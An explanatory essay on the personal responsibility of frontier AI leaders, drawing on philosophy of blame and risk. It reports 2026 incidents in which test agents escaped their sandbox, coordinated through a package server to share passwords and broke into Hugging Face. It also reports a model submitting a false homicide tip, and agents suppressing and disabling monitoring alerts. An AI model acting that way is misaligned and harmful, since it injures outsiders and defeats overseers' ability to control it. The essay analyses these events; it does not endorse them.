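# The personal responsibility of AI company leaders for the risks they create, and public trust in their integrity

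## Who decides, what they have said about the danger, and what responsibility means

Frontier developers are companies that train AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the best known. A handful of people run these companies, and several of those people have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, even the death of everyone. They continue to build it and give reasons for doing so. Leaders here means the chief executives, founders, chief scientists and directors with power over whether a company trains or releases a system. What they personally owe everyone else is a question of ethics and law, but the answer also depends on who decides what and what they knew when they decided.

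### The leaders and their decisions

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015 and is its chief executive. Greg Brockman is its president. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, where Alexandr Wang heads the AI division. Elon Musk runs xAI, along with Tesla and SpaceX.

Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind in 2010 and led it until 5 August 2026, when he gave up what he called his "day-to-day operational responsibilities" to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now oversees the development of the Gemini models and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO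 Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). So Hassabis still speaks for the laboratory on safety, but Kavukcuoglu and Pichai would presumably decide whether to hold back a Gemini model.

The decisions that matter most are whether to train a more capable system, whether to release it and to whom, whether to pause when something goes wrong, and whether to tell outsiders about it. Altman talks about all of these as his company's decisions. In the interview that Fortune published as *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that OpenAI should neither train nor deploy a model without a credible safety case, which is an argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it is aligned (does what people intend). He also wanted companies to investigate and report serious accidents more openly. Mint quotes him as saying he would be happy to apologise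 to investors and announce a decision "extremely against your financial interest right now".

Outsiders in the United States have little power to overrule an AI company's decisions about risk, if Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, is right about current federal law and the changes Anthropic wanted. The White House has tools such as export controls, but they were not designed for catastrophic AI risk. Late in 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately became public. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could seek an order to halt training. The Secretary would have to persuade a single federal court in Washington that the danger was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work, and the order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin argues that Anthropic would mostly end up deciding for itself whether to stop. He grants that the company has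 reason to fear giving wide discretion to an administration in which some officials are hostile to it, but he thinks the obvious remedy is to leave the power with the states as well. Anthropic published a long defence and promised to rewrite the clauses that override state law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and attributed the problem to communication.

The leaders also decide without knowing much about what the other companies are doing. When an interviewer asked Altman in November 2026 whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he answered "I don't know" and said he thought Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing either. He blamed a "race dynamic in the fog of war" (TheWrap, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

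### What they have said about the danger

People in the field talk about "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster. Amodei says he hates the term, but he has answered the question several times. In July 2023 he guessed that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong, as Fortune (2023) reported. On 17 September 2025, at a conference in Washington, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), which records the remark, defines p(doom) more narrowly, as the chance that AI destroys humanity. But "really, really badly" could also cover a permanent dictatorship or a pandemic that most people survive, so quoting the 25% as his estimate of human extinction attributes to him a claim he did not make on that occasion.

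Musk's estimate of the risk has barely changed. He told a summit in Riyadh in October 2024 that AI was "most likely going to be great", with a chance of perhaps 10% to 20% "that it goes bad" (Fortune, 2024). *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*, a column by Francis Fong, reports that he has since repeated the range to The Economist, this time for the annihilation of humanity. His remark most relevant to responsibility came in July 2025, after xAI released its Grok 4 model, when he said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility of a bad outcome, since he would at least like to be alive to see it (Axios).

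Altman's best-known statement is about how much risk is tolerable, but people easily mistake it for an estimate of the risk. He made it on 11 September 2026 in an interview with Fortune's editor-in-chief, who first reported the meeting in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026). That week an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about extinction, and one of the researcher's former colleagues had put the odds above one in ten. Altman said that nobody could accept a "10% chance of killing everybody" before the decade is over, as quoted in Business Standard's *No IPO in 2026, firm to prioritise safety* (2026). *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026) later reported that he insisted OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not. Twelve days after the interview, he went further in a speech to the UN Security Council. *Sam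 Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised his position as being that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable.

These are different standards. In the interview Altman added that nobody should take a risk "anywhere close to that", which leaves room for some much smaller risk, but he did not say how small. Taken literally, his statement to the Security Council rules out any work with a catastrophic risk above zero. It is hard to see how a developer meets that standard while its chief executive says, as Altman did to Fortune, that the technology has reached a point of "great potential and real risk" and that no laboratory has solved alignment. He does say that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model that autumn, poses no existential threat. By 30 November he and Brockman had settled on a third position. As summarised in the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT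 Turns 4* (2026), they wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that gives up human control. *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted his older remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", with some great companies in the meantime.

Google's executives mostly decline to put a number on the risk. Hassabis accepts that it is "non-zero" but dismisses precise percentages as "nonsense because no one knows", according to a summary of one of his interviews, TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the risk is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing. Ibrahim, like Altman and Amodei, signed a 2023 statement from the Center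 for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. Pichai said in 2025 that he was optimistic, though "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

Meta's leaders have argued more about how to respond to the danger than about how large it is. In September 2026, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia pushed back against calls for a slowdown, as Mint reported. Wang wrote in November that people should not accept handing society over to AI (reported in Romanian in Antena 3's *Şeful Anthropic neagă orice intenţie de a vedea omenirea renunţând*). The bluntest rejection of the extinction warnings came from government. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon rejected the warning that followed the September resignation, and President Trump told a reporter that "It's going to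 be fine".

These percentages are estimates rather than measurements, and they do not all refer to the same thing. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped to found the field, gives 10% to 20% for human extinction within three decades. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gives more than 10% within one decade. Amodei gave no date for his 25%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside a laboratory a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would board an aircraft on those odds. Hassabis therefore has a point about precision, but it does not help a leader much, because a person who cannot say whether the chance of killing everyone is 2% or 20% has at least as much reason for care as one who is sure that it is 10%.

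The numbers at least show that the leaders knew there was a danger. In the filing for its stock market listing in October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks without proper safeguards, as reported in Gulf News' *We asked Claude if Anthropic's AI could be a 'catastrophic risk'*. The warning doesn't include a probability, but it makes it awkward to claim later that nobody foresaw the danger.

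### The agent incidents of 2026

Until 2026, most of this concerned the future. Then AI agents, models that carry out long series of actions on computers by themselves, began to enter other people's systems.

The most widely cited case took place in July, when OpenAI was testing agents that ran on an unreleased model. The agents got out of the environment that was supposed to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of AI models and data. Private data was copied into a public dataset. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that about 700 agents took part, according to OKdiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026). The agents' logs show that they discovered one another and worked together on the intrusion. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered it, and company officials said it happened without their knowledge,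 according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*.

On 17 September OpenAI published six more cases of agents out of control, and Shontell mentions reports that models had turned up on a dozen other websites. Altman told her that the Hugging Face episode had surprised him and had led to the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy. He resisted calling the wider set of incidents a total loss of control, but said, "It's all bad. It all shouldn't happen." In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the July break-in, alleging that OpenAI had failed to contain its experimental systems adequately. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

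Other companies also had trouble with their models. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted a false tip about a homicide to the police. This was a different sort of incident because the harm falls on the officers who must follow up the tip and anyone it might implicate. Hassabis, by then speaking as chair, called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots" in The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'* (2026). He thought they were fairly minor because the systems "aren't that powerful yet", but expected that they could become major within a year or two without more work on security. Amodei was more pessimistic, writing in September that within a year a similar incident could end with AI "taking over the entire internet".

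Both are forecasts by men who run companies, and the incidents do not prove either one. The Hugging Face case establishes only that a leading developer lost control of agents during its own test and that another company suffered the intrusion.

### Four senses of responsibility

Who was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face? The question sounds like one question, but people who argue over it are often answering different ones. A simpler accident helps. A ship's captain is asleep in his cabin while the mate, alone on the bridge, runs the ship aground. (The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made similar distinctions in 1968 with a captain who drank.)

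Something is causally responsible for the grounding if it helped cause it. The mate did so by steering badly, and a strong current may have too. A current has no mind and deserves no blame, so causal responsibility alone does not amount to guilt. It is harder to say whether the captain's sleep was also a cause, because philosophers disagree about whether an absence can cause anything.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, whoever holds it. A ship's captain is responsible for its safety even when he is asleep and someone else is steering, so the owners will want him to explain an accident before they know whether he did anything wrong.

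A person is morally responsible for something when it is fitting to praise or blame them for it, and that depends heavily on the details. Few people would blame the captain if he had finished a long watch and left a rested, competent mate in charge in open water. More would blame him if he knew the mate had been drinking, or if he had gone to bed after telling the passengers over dinner that there was a fair chance of hitting the rocks that night.

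Legal responsibility is any penalty or duty to pay compensation that a court or licensing authority can impose. A ship's captain who did nothing blameworthy can still be legally responsible if the law holds him liable for whatever happens aboard. If the law applies only to the company that owns the ship, he has no legal responsibility even if he behaved disgracefully.

In the Hugging Face case, the causes include the agents' actions and the choices of the staff who built and ran the test. Responsibility by role is easy to assign, since Altman heads the company and its safeguards are part of his job. The lawsuit reportedly makes allegations about OpenAI's conduct, which leaves open whether any individual could be held legally liable. Moral responsibility is harder to judge. Altman had signed a warning about extinction three years before, so he can hardly say that he thought the technology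 harmless. But signing a general warning doesn't show that he knew of this particular hazard, and he says that the break-in surprised him. His blame, if he deserves any, depends on what he had reason to check and what he could have changed in a company where many other people designed, approved and ran the work.

What are AI company leaders personally responsible for, beyond the duties of their job? Is it enough for them to be honest and careful, or does the public need protection that doesn't depend on their character? And what would someone who will never see inside these companies need to know before it made sense to trust their leaders?

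## When one person can be blamed for a risk that thousands helped to create

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an act if and only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. Someone who knocks over a vase during a seizure lacks the control, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the vial lacks the knowledge.

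### Control and knowledge at the top of a company

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes one standard idea of control, which is that the person could have done something else. Chief executives have this kind of control over their own decisions. Altman can pause training, delay a release or move engineers from one job to another, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI did all three. Competition makes such decisions expensive, but it doesn't make them impossible. Losing customers to a rival doesn't excuse a company the way a gun to the head excuses a clerk who opens the safe.

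Altman has much less control over what happens further down. A chief executive doesn't choose which software flaw an agent exploits, and engineers decide whether an alert matters. If he is to blame for an accident, it is mostly because of the rules, staffing and tests he approved or neglected.

Knowledge is harder to judge because it comes in degrees. Altman knew that AI could be dangerous in general. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that his company, OpenAI, had warned of a more specific hazard, AI-powered cyberattacks, for nearly a decade. But Altman seems not to have known about the attack on Hugging Face while it was going on. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that, by his account, he learned its scale from a message in which a member of the security team said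 they had never seen anything like it.

Philosophers disagree about whether people are responsible only for the consequences they foresaw, a debate that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* surveys. If blame requires actual foresight, a leader can escape it by making sure that no bad news reaches him, which most people would find hard to accept.

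### Ignorance that began as a choice

Tracing is one way to avoid that result. A driver too drunk to notice a red light has little control when he crashes, but he had plenty when he began drinking with his car keys in his pocket. His responsibility for the crash comes from that earlier choice, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as "tracing" responsibility back to a time when he did meet the conditions for it. The same applies to ignorance. A mine owner who throws away the inspector's letters unopened really doesn't know that the roof is weak, but he is still to blame when it falls because he chose not to find out.

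A chief executive is more likely never to have asked about security alerts than to have written a memo refusing to hear about them. Fernando Rudy takes up this kind of case in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*. He accepts that ignorance excuses people unless they are culpable for the ignorance itself, but he thinks tracing relies on too narrow an idea of control, and he proposes one based on a person's capacities. Roughly, someone who could have noticed a danger, and ought to have, can be at fault without ever having decided to look away. This account fits large organisations better, though people would then have to argue about what a busy person ought to have noticed.

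The philosopher Manuel Vargas raised another difficulty for tracing. The earlier choice may have been so remote that nobody making it could have foreseen where it would lead. An executive who set up his company's reporting lines five years ago couldn't have imagined hundreds of AI agents sharing stolen passwords. A reasonable reply is that he only needed to be able to foresee the general kind of trouble, such as bad news about safety arriving late.

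Some philosophers prefer to avoid tracing. *Tracing the Epistemic Condition* builds on an earlier argument that recklessness or negligence can explain cases in which a person lacks control, and examines whether the same approach works for ignorance. On this approach, the mine owner's fault is carelessness with other people's lives, and blame need not be transferred from one moment to another. For an AI company, it makes little difference which theory is right, because both focus on what leaders did before the accident to find out about danger.

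### Many hands

When a large organisation causes harm, dozens of people may each have done something small. One person designs a test, another decides which safeguards apply to it, and a third lets the test continue after an alert. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which was about governments. He rejected two common solutions. Hierarchical responsibility blames only the person at the top, even if subordinates hid the facts from him. Collective responsibility blames the whole group, including people who objected or had nothing to do with the harm. Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by whether her actions or omissions contributed to the outcome and whether she acted willingly and with enough knowledge.

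Several people may be to blame, each only for their own part, such as ignoring an alert or designing a test. A chief executive can be responsible for something that nobody below him controls, such as whether one team has to tell another what it has seen. Thompson's later *Designing Responsibility* (2017) emphasises how complex organisations can make clear in advance who must answer for what.

Machines that learn seem to make it even harder to assign blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the maker or operator of such a machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, and so cannot fairly be blamed for it. The machine can't be blamed either. Society then has to either stop using these machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

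But unpredictability can itself be a known danger. A zookeeper who leaves the tiger's cage unlocked can't predict which visitor it will attack, but nobody would accept that as a defence. People who build systems they know are unpredictable can limit what those systems can reach, watch them closely and decide beforehand who has to switch them off. If nobody has those duties, whoever should have assigned them is at fault. The only harms left with nobody to blame are those that nobody could have guarded against with reasonable care, which we already call accidents.

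Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem further in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It may be hard to find someone to blame, people may be unable to explain what a system did, officials may be unable to account for it in public, and engineers may fail to recognise their own duties. A company could close one of these gaps and leave the others open. For instance, OpenAI might explain in detail how an accident happened without anyone learning which manager should have prevented it.

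In the Hugging Face case, several critics deny that there is any gap. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the break-in "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that talk of rogue agents gives the company a ready defence. They describe the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards, since people at OpenAI set both the agents' goals and their limits. They go too far in claiming that there is no evidence that these agents could not be controlled, because the agents used unknown flaws to get past a test environment that OpenAI had checked. But their main point holds, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit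 security flaws and so had reason to expect that they might find some.

### The company as an agent

People often say that OpenAI did something without meaning any particular person. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that this can be literally true, because an organisation can form judgements and act on them in ways that don't simply match its members' views. Suppose three directors must decide whether to test a dangerous model. They agree that the test should go ahead only if the model can't escape and the monitoring works.

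| | Is the model contained? | Does the monitoring work? | Run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on the two factual questions and acts on the results, it runs a test that two of its three directors oppose. Pettit concluded from cases like this that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call that conclusion too quick. The second and third directors could have foreseen that the votes would result in the test and demanded a final vote on the test itself.

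Treating the company as an agent is still useful because it lets a government demand that the company repair damage and change how it works before anyone has established which employee did what. California's suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, along with up to 100 defendants whom the state may identify later, but it does not name Altman. The company's responsibility does not reduce that of its members, however. List and Pettit hold that individuals can still answer for what they did on the group's behalf and for how they organised it. A chief executive therefore has more to answer for than most, since he has more influence than anyone over how the company makes decisions.

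### Why the blame cannot be divided by a thousand

Another excuse is that, in companies this large, each person bears only a small part of the responsibility. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this way of counting the "share-of-the-total" view and argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake.

Suppose that building some system carries a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. The expected number of deaths is 1% of 8 billion, or 80 million. This figure is a way of comparing risks, not a prediction, since in this example either everyone dies or nobody does. Now suppose that 1,000 people contributed to the system. A simple but questionable way to assign responsibility is to divide the 80 million equally, which makes each person responsible for 80,000 expected deaths.

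The company could then halve each person's share of responsibility, to 40,000, by hiring another 1,000 people, even though the danger would stay the same. This is one sign that dividing responsibility this way is a mistake.

Parfit thought we should look instead at the difference each person makes. Suppose the chief executive could reduce the risk from 1% to 0.9% by insisting on three more months of testing. With 8 billion people at risk, that would prevent 8 million expected deaths, a hundred times his supposed share. An engineer whose work has no effect on the risk makes a difference of zero. If two directors can each veto the project, either could prevent all 80 million expected deaths. Their figures add up to 160 million, twice the total, so responsibility can't be a fixed quantity that people divide.

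Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. Suppose a board of five votes unanimously to go ahead when three votes would have been enough. Any one director can truthfully say that voting no would have changed nothing, but if that were an excuse, nobody would be responsible for a decision that all five made. So the directors have to ask what they are doing together as well as what each could change alone, and the number of other people who work at the company is irrelevant to both questions.

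### Risk that has not yet become harm

Most of the danger that AI leaders talk about has not happened and may never happen, but they may still have wronged people by exposing them to it. If a man loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, nearly everyone would say he did something terrible to her, even if the gun doesn't fire and she never finds out. So it seems that imposing a risk can be wrong in itself.

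Exposing other people to risk can't always be wrong, or nobody could drive to work. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can give way when the risk belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving more or less qualifies, because most people whom cars endanger also travel in them and have some influence over speed limits and driving tests.

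Frontier AI fits this description badly. A few companies create the risk for the whole world, their owners stand to gain far more than most of the people exposed to it, and those people have almost no say in the rules. Defenders of the technology can point to benefits for almost everyone, such as new medicines and cheap expert advice. Giving the people exposed to the risk more say would strengthen the case for accepting it, even if the technology stayed the same.

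Consent is the usual way to make a serious risk acceptable. A patient can agree to an operation that has a 10% chance of killing her, because the life and the benefit are both hers. Nobody can ask 8 billion people for their agreement, and if one person's refusal could block a project, nobody could build a power station. Someone who uses ChatGPT clearly hasn't consented to a chance of extinction, and certainly hasn't consented on behalf of people who don't use it. The nearest substitute is probably permission from governments that answer to the people at risk. A leader's sincere belief that the gamble is worthwhile can't replace that permission.

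Altman and Brockman defend exposing the public to some risk. Infobae reports Altman's view that releasing systems step by step is the only known way to make them safe, because some dangers appear only in real use. Brockman added that he would not want to be responsible for switching on a finished system that had never been exposed to the outside world. This is a good argument for releasing weaker systems first, if someone is going to build the stronger ones anyway. It does little to justify the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test that OpenAI meant to keep isolated and that nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in.

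Should we blame people less for taking a gamble if it succeeds? Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made this problem famous in 1976 under the name of moral luck. Nagel compared drivers who are equally careless. One hits a child who runs into the road, and another drives home without meeting anyone. We blame the first far more, although the only difference between them was outside their control.

If 100 leaders, each on a different planet, each took a 1% risk of killing everyone there, on average 99 would succeed. People might well celebrate those 99 as visionaries, even though they were as reckless as the one who failed. Success is also poor evidence that a leader was careful, because a leader who takes a 1% risk avoids disaster 99% of the time, and one who takes a 0.01% risk avoids it 99.99% of the time.

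Williams was less willing to ignore results. He imagined a version of the painter Gauguin who abandons his family to make great art, and thought that success might justify the choice to the painter himself, but not necessarily to his family. The leader of an AI company that cures several diseases might look back without regret, while the people he put in danger still have a complaint.

Extinction also differs from both examples because nobody would be left to blame anyone. If we wait for the outcome before judging leaders, we will only judge the ones whose gambles didn't end in extinction. We have to judge them earlier, by their decisions and by accidents that could have been much worse.

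### Who could have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion

July's break-in was one of those accidents, and it followed weeks of warnings. The table lists these warnings, based on accounts from OpenAI, Axios, and Nguyen and colleagues. The agents had used Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, as a message board to swap files and passwords.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
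|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Left the agents running |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which they traced to the message board | Decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory | Removed passwords, rebuilt the system and resumed testing |
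| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of passwords and accounts | Investigated, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The main attack took place between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI learned of it about a week late. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Nguyen and colleagues report that one copy of a model was still running on 29 July.

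California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". That is a fair description of the general risk that agents of this kind might escape and attack someone, at least from 27 June, when staff knew that agents were using the message board to move through the network. It is too strong for the details of the attack, because the agents combined several flaws that were new to everyone. OpenAI wrote in its technical report, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary for the public, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have", which comes close to admitting fault, while the first wording admits only that it was possible to act sooner.

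Several people could have prevented it. The staff on call in June could have stopped the test, and so could whoever approved restarting it in July. The person who approved the restart seems the most open to blame, because they had just learned that agents had taken over part of the company's own systems. OpenAI writes that the people leading the July response did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was, which may excuse them. But others in the company did know about the board, and senior management was responsible for making sure that information reached the people who needed it.

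Someone had also left the test without the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere, in which software checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI says the current version of that monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitors after the event to catch this sort of behaviour. OpenAI has a good reason to remove some safeguards during tests, because it needs to learn what a model can do without them, but that doesn't justify leaving the model unmonitored.

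OpenAI names no individual in its account and does not place Altman in any of these decisions, so there is no basis for saying that he ignored the warnings. The better case against him is that he failed to set up the clearer rules that the company wrote after the break-in, on who must be told about a problem, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Rules like these take little effort, and no one needed to foresee the particular attack to want them. As a chief executive who had publicly warned of extinction, Altman had every reason to ask whether they existed. If he didn't ask, he is to blame for that, though it is a lesser fault than knowingly letting the attack happen.

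OpenAI says California's lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was careful. No court has ruled on the allegations.

A second break-in would be harder to excuse, because OpenAI's leaders could no longer claim that they didn't know about the hazard or had no means of dealing with it. The company has published an account of how its agents escaped a test, worked together and attacked outsiders. TheWrap reports that the leaders moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, which shows how much they can change when they want to.

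However, many of the incidents that came to light in the autumn happened before the July break-in, so they don't count as second incidents. For example, the lawsuit cites access to non-public data on Australian government websites, which took place in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The same article says the more than 80 losses of control in the complaint are cases that OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Cases from before the break-in suggest that the company had more to notice at the time, but they can't show that its leaders failed to learn from what happened in July, because that depends on what they decided afterwards.

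More troubling, OpenAI said in early October that it had discovered that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Much of its plan for preventing another incident like the one involving Hugging Face relies on monitoring. If agents disable monitoring and escape again, OpenAI's leaders will have known beforehand that this safeguard could fail. They might still show that they took every other reasonable precaution, but they would also have to explain why they ran the test at all.

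## The argument that someone less careful would build it anyway

The leaders who warn about catastrophe could simply stop building. Their usual reason for carrying on is that someone less careful would build the same systems, so stopping would achieve nothing and might make things worse. This is the replaceability argument. Arms exporters used it long before anyone had built a chatbot, and written out in full it goes like this:

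1. Somebody will build the technology whatever we do.
2. We are more careful than whoever would take our place.
3. Our taking part does not make the race more dangerous.
4. Therefore we may take part, and perhaps we must.

The conclusion also relies on the assumption, rarely stated, that doing something dangerous is acceptable if it reduces the total danger in the world. Some philosophers deny this. The claim that careful people must take part is also much stronger than the claim that they may. It implies that a gifted engineer who refuses to work on frontier AI is doing something wrong, which hardly anyone believes.

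Geoffrey Hinton gave a shorter version of this argument in May 2023, when he said he regretted his life's work because people could misuse AI. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023). He was right to call it an excuse, because someone who makes an excuse admits that the act was bad and asks for less blame, while someone who offers a justification denies that it was bad. Hinton claimed only that somebody else would have done the work, not that they would have done it worse. Even the excuse is doubtful in his case, since he worked on neural networks for decades while most researchers ignored them, and somebody else would probably have taken longer.

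### How OpenAI and Anthropic used it

Sam Altman made most of the argument in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which became public years later through their lawsuit. He wrote that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The announcement that launched OpenAI that December said only that the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests, and did not mention Google.

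OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This fits the argument well, because a company that joined the race only to keep careless people from winning has no reason to race against careful ones. OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing in 2026. Presumably OpenAI's leaders think Anthropic either doesn't fit the description or isn't close enough to human-level AI.

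Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes its leaders as so concerned with safety that they broke away from OpenAI. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic calls its position a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others who care less about safety. The company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) adds that some safety research is only possible on the most capable models, which is a separate reason for building them that would hold even if every rival were just as careful.

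### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams described the best-known test case in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist isn't keen on the weapons either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. If George refuses, the post will go to another chemist who has no scruples and would probably advance the research faster.

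If only outcomes matter, George should obviously take the job. Williams thought many people would wonder whether that could be right. In his view, the calculation leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. According to Pomona College's teaching notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), his complaint is that utilitarianism holds people responsible for too much, including what other people do. If George declines and the other chemist develops a worse weapon, the weapon is the other chemist's doing. Likewise, if Anthropic closed and a rival released a dangerous model, the rival's leaders couldn't say that Anthropic had left them no choice.

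Defenders of the argument can reply with the case of Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the German war effort. About 1,200 Jewish prisoners survived because they worked for him. Hardly anyone thinks he should have refused and left the factories to an ordinary Nazi manager. So it can be right to take part in something terrible because of who would otherwise do it, and a moral theory that forbids this in every case is hard to believe.

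But Schindler did good partly because his last arms factory produced almost no usable ammunition. George could also work slowly. Talanker (2021), in *George the Chemist*, treats his choice as a dilemma about sabotage and duplicity, since he would have to hide his opinions to get the post. A frontier developer can't help by working badly or slowly, because its plan works only if it stays near the front, which means building powerful systems about as quickly as the people it is worried about.

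Jonathan Glover returned to the example of the weapons scientist in his 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He was more sympathetic than Williams to judging acts by their results. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), he held that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. He thought that when someone refuses to take part just to keep his own hands clean, other people will probably suffer for it.

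Glover also saw that the argument would excuse a hired killer or, in his apartheid-era example, a torturer for the South African police, since somebody will always take the job. He answered that acts which seem to make no difference usually do make one. A scientist who takes the weapons job gives up the chance to do something more useful, and the applicant he displaces might not do it instead. He makes the research look more respectable to colleagues who value his opinion, and if he later campaigns against it he looks like a hypocrite. If he plans to work slowly, he has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

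Glover admitted that these side effects might be too weak to settle the matter for an obscure scientist like George, with a large family to feed, but he thought they could be enormous for someone like Bertrand Russell. AI leaders are much more like Russell. When Amodei builds a system that he thinks could be catastrophic, others in the field learn that a person who takes the danger seriously considers building it acceptable. If he closed the company and explained why, it would be front-page news around the world. So the claim that refusing would make no difference is least plausible for the people who run the companies.

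### When joining lowers the risk and when it raises it

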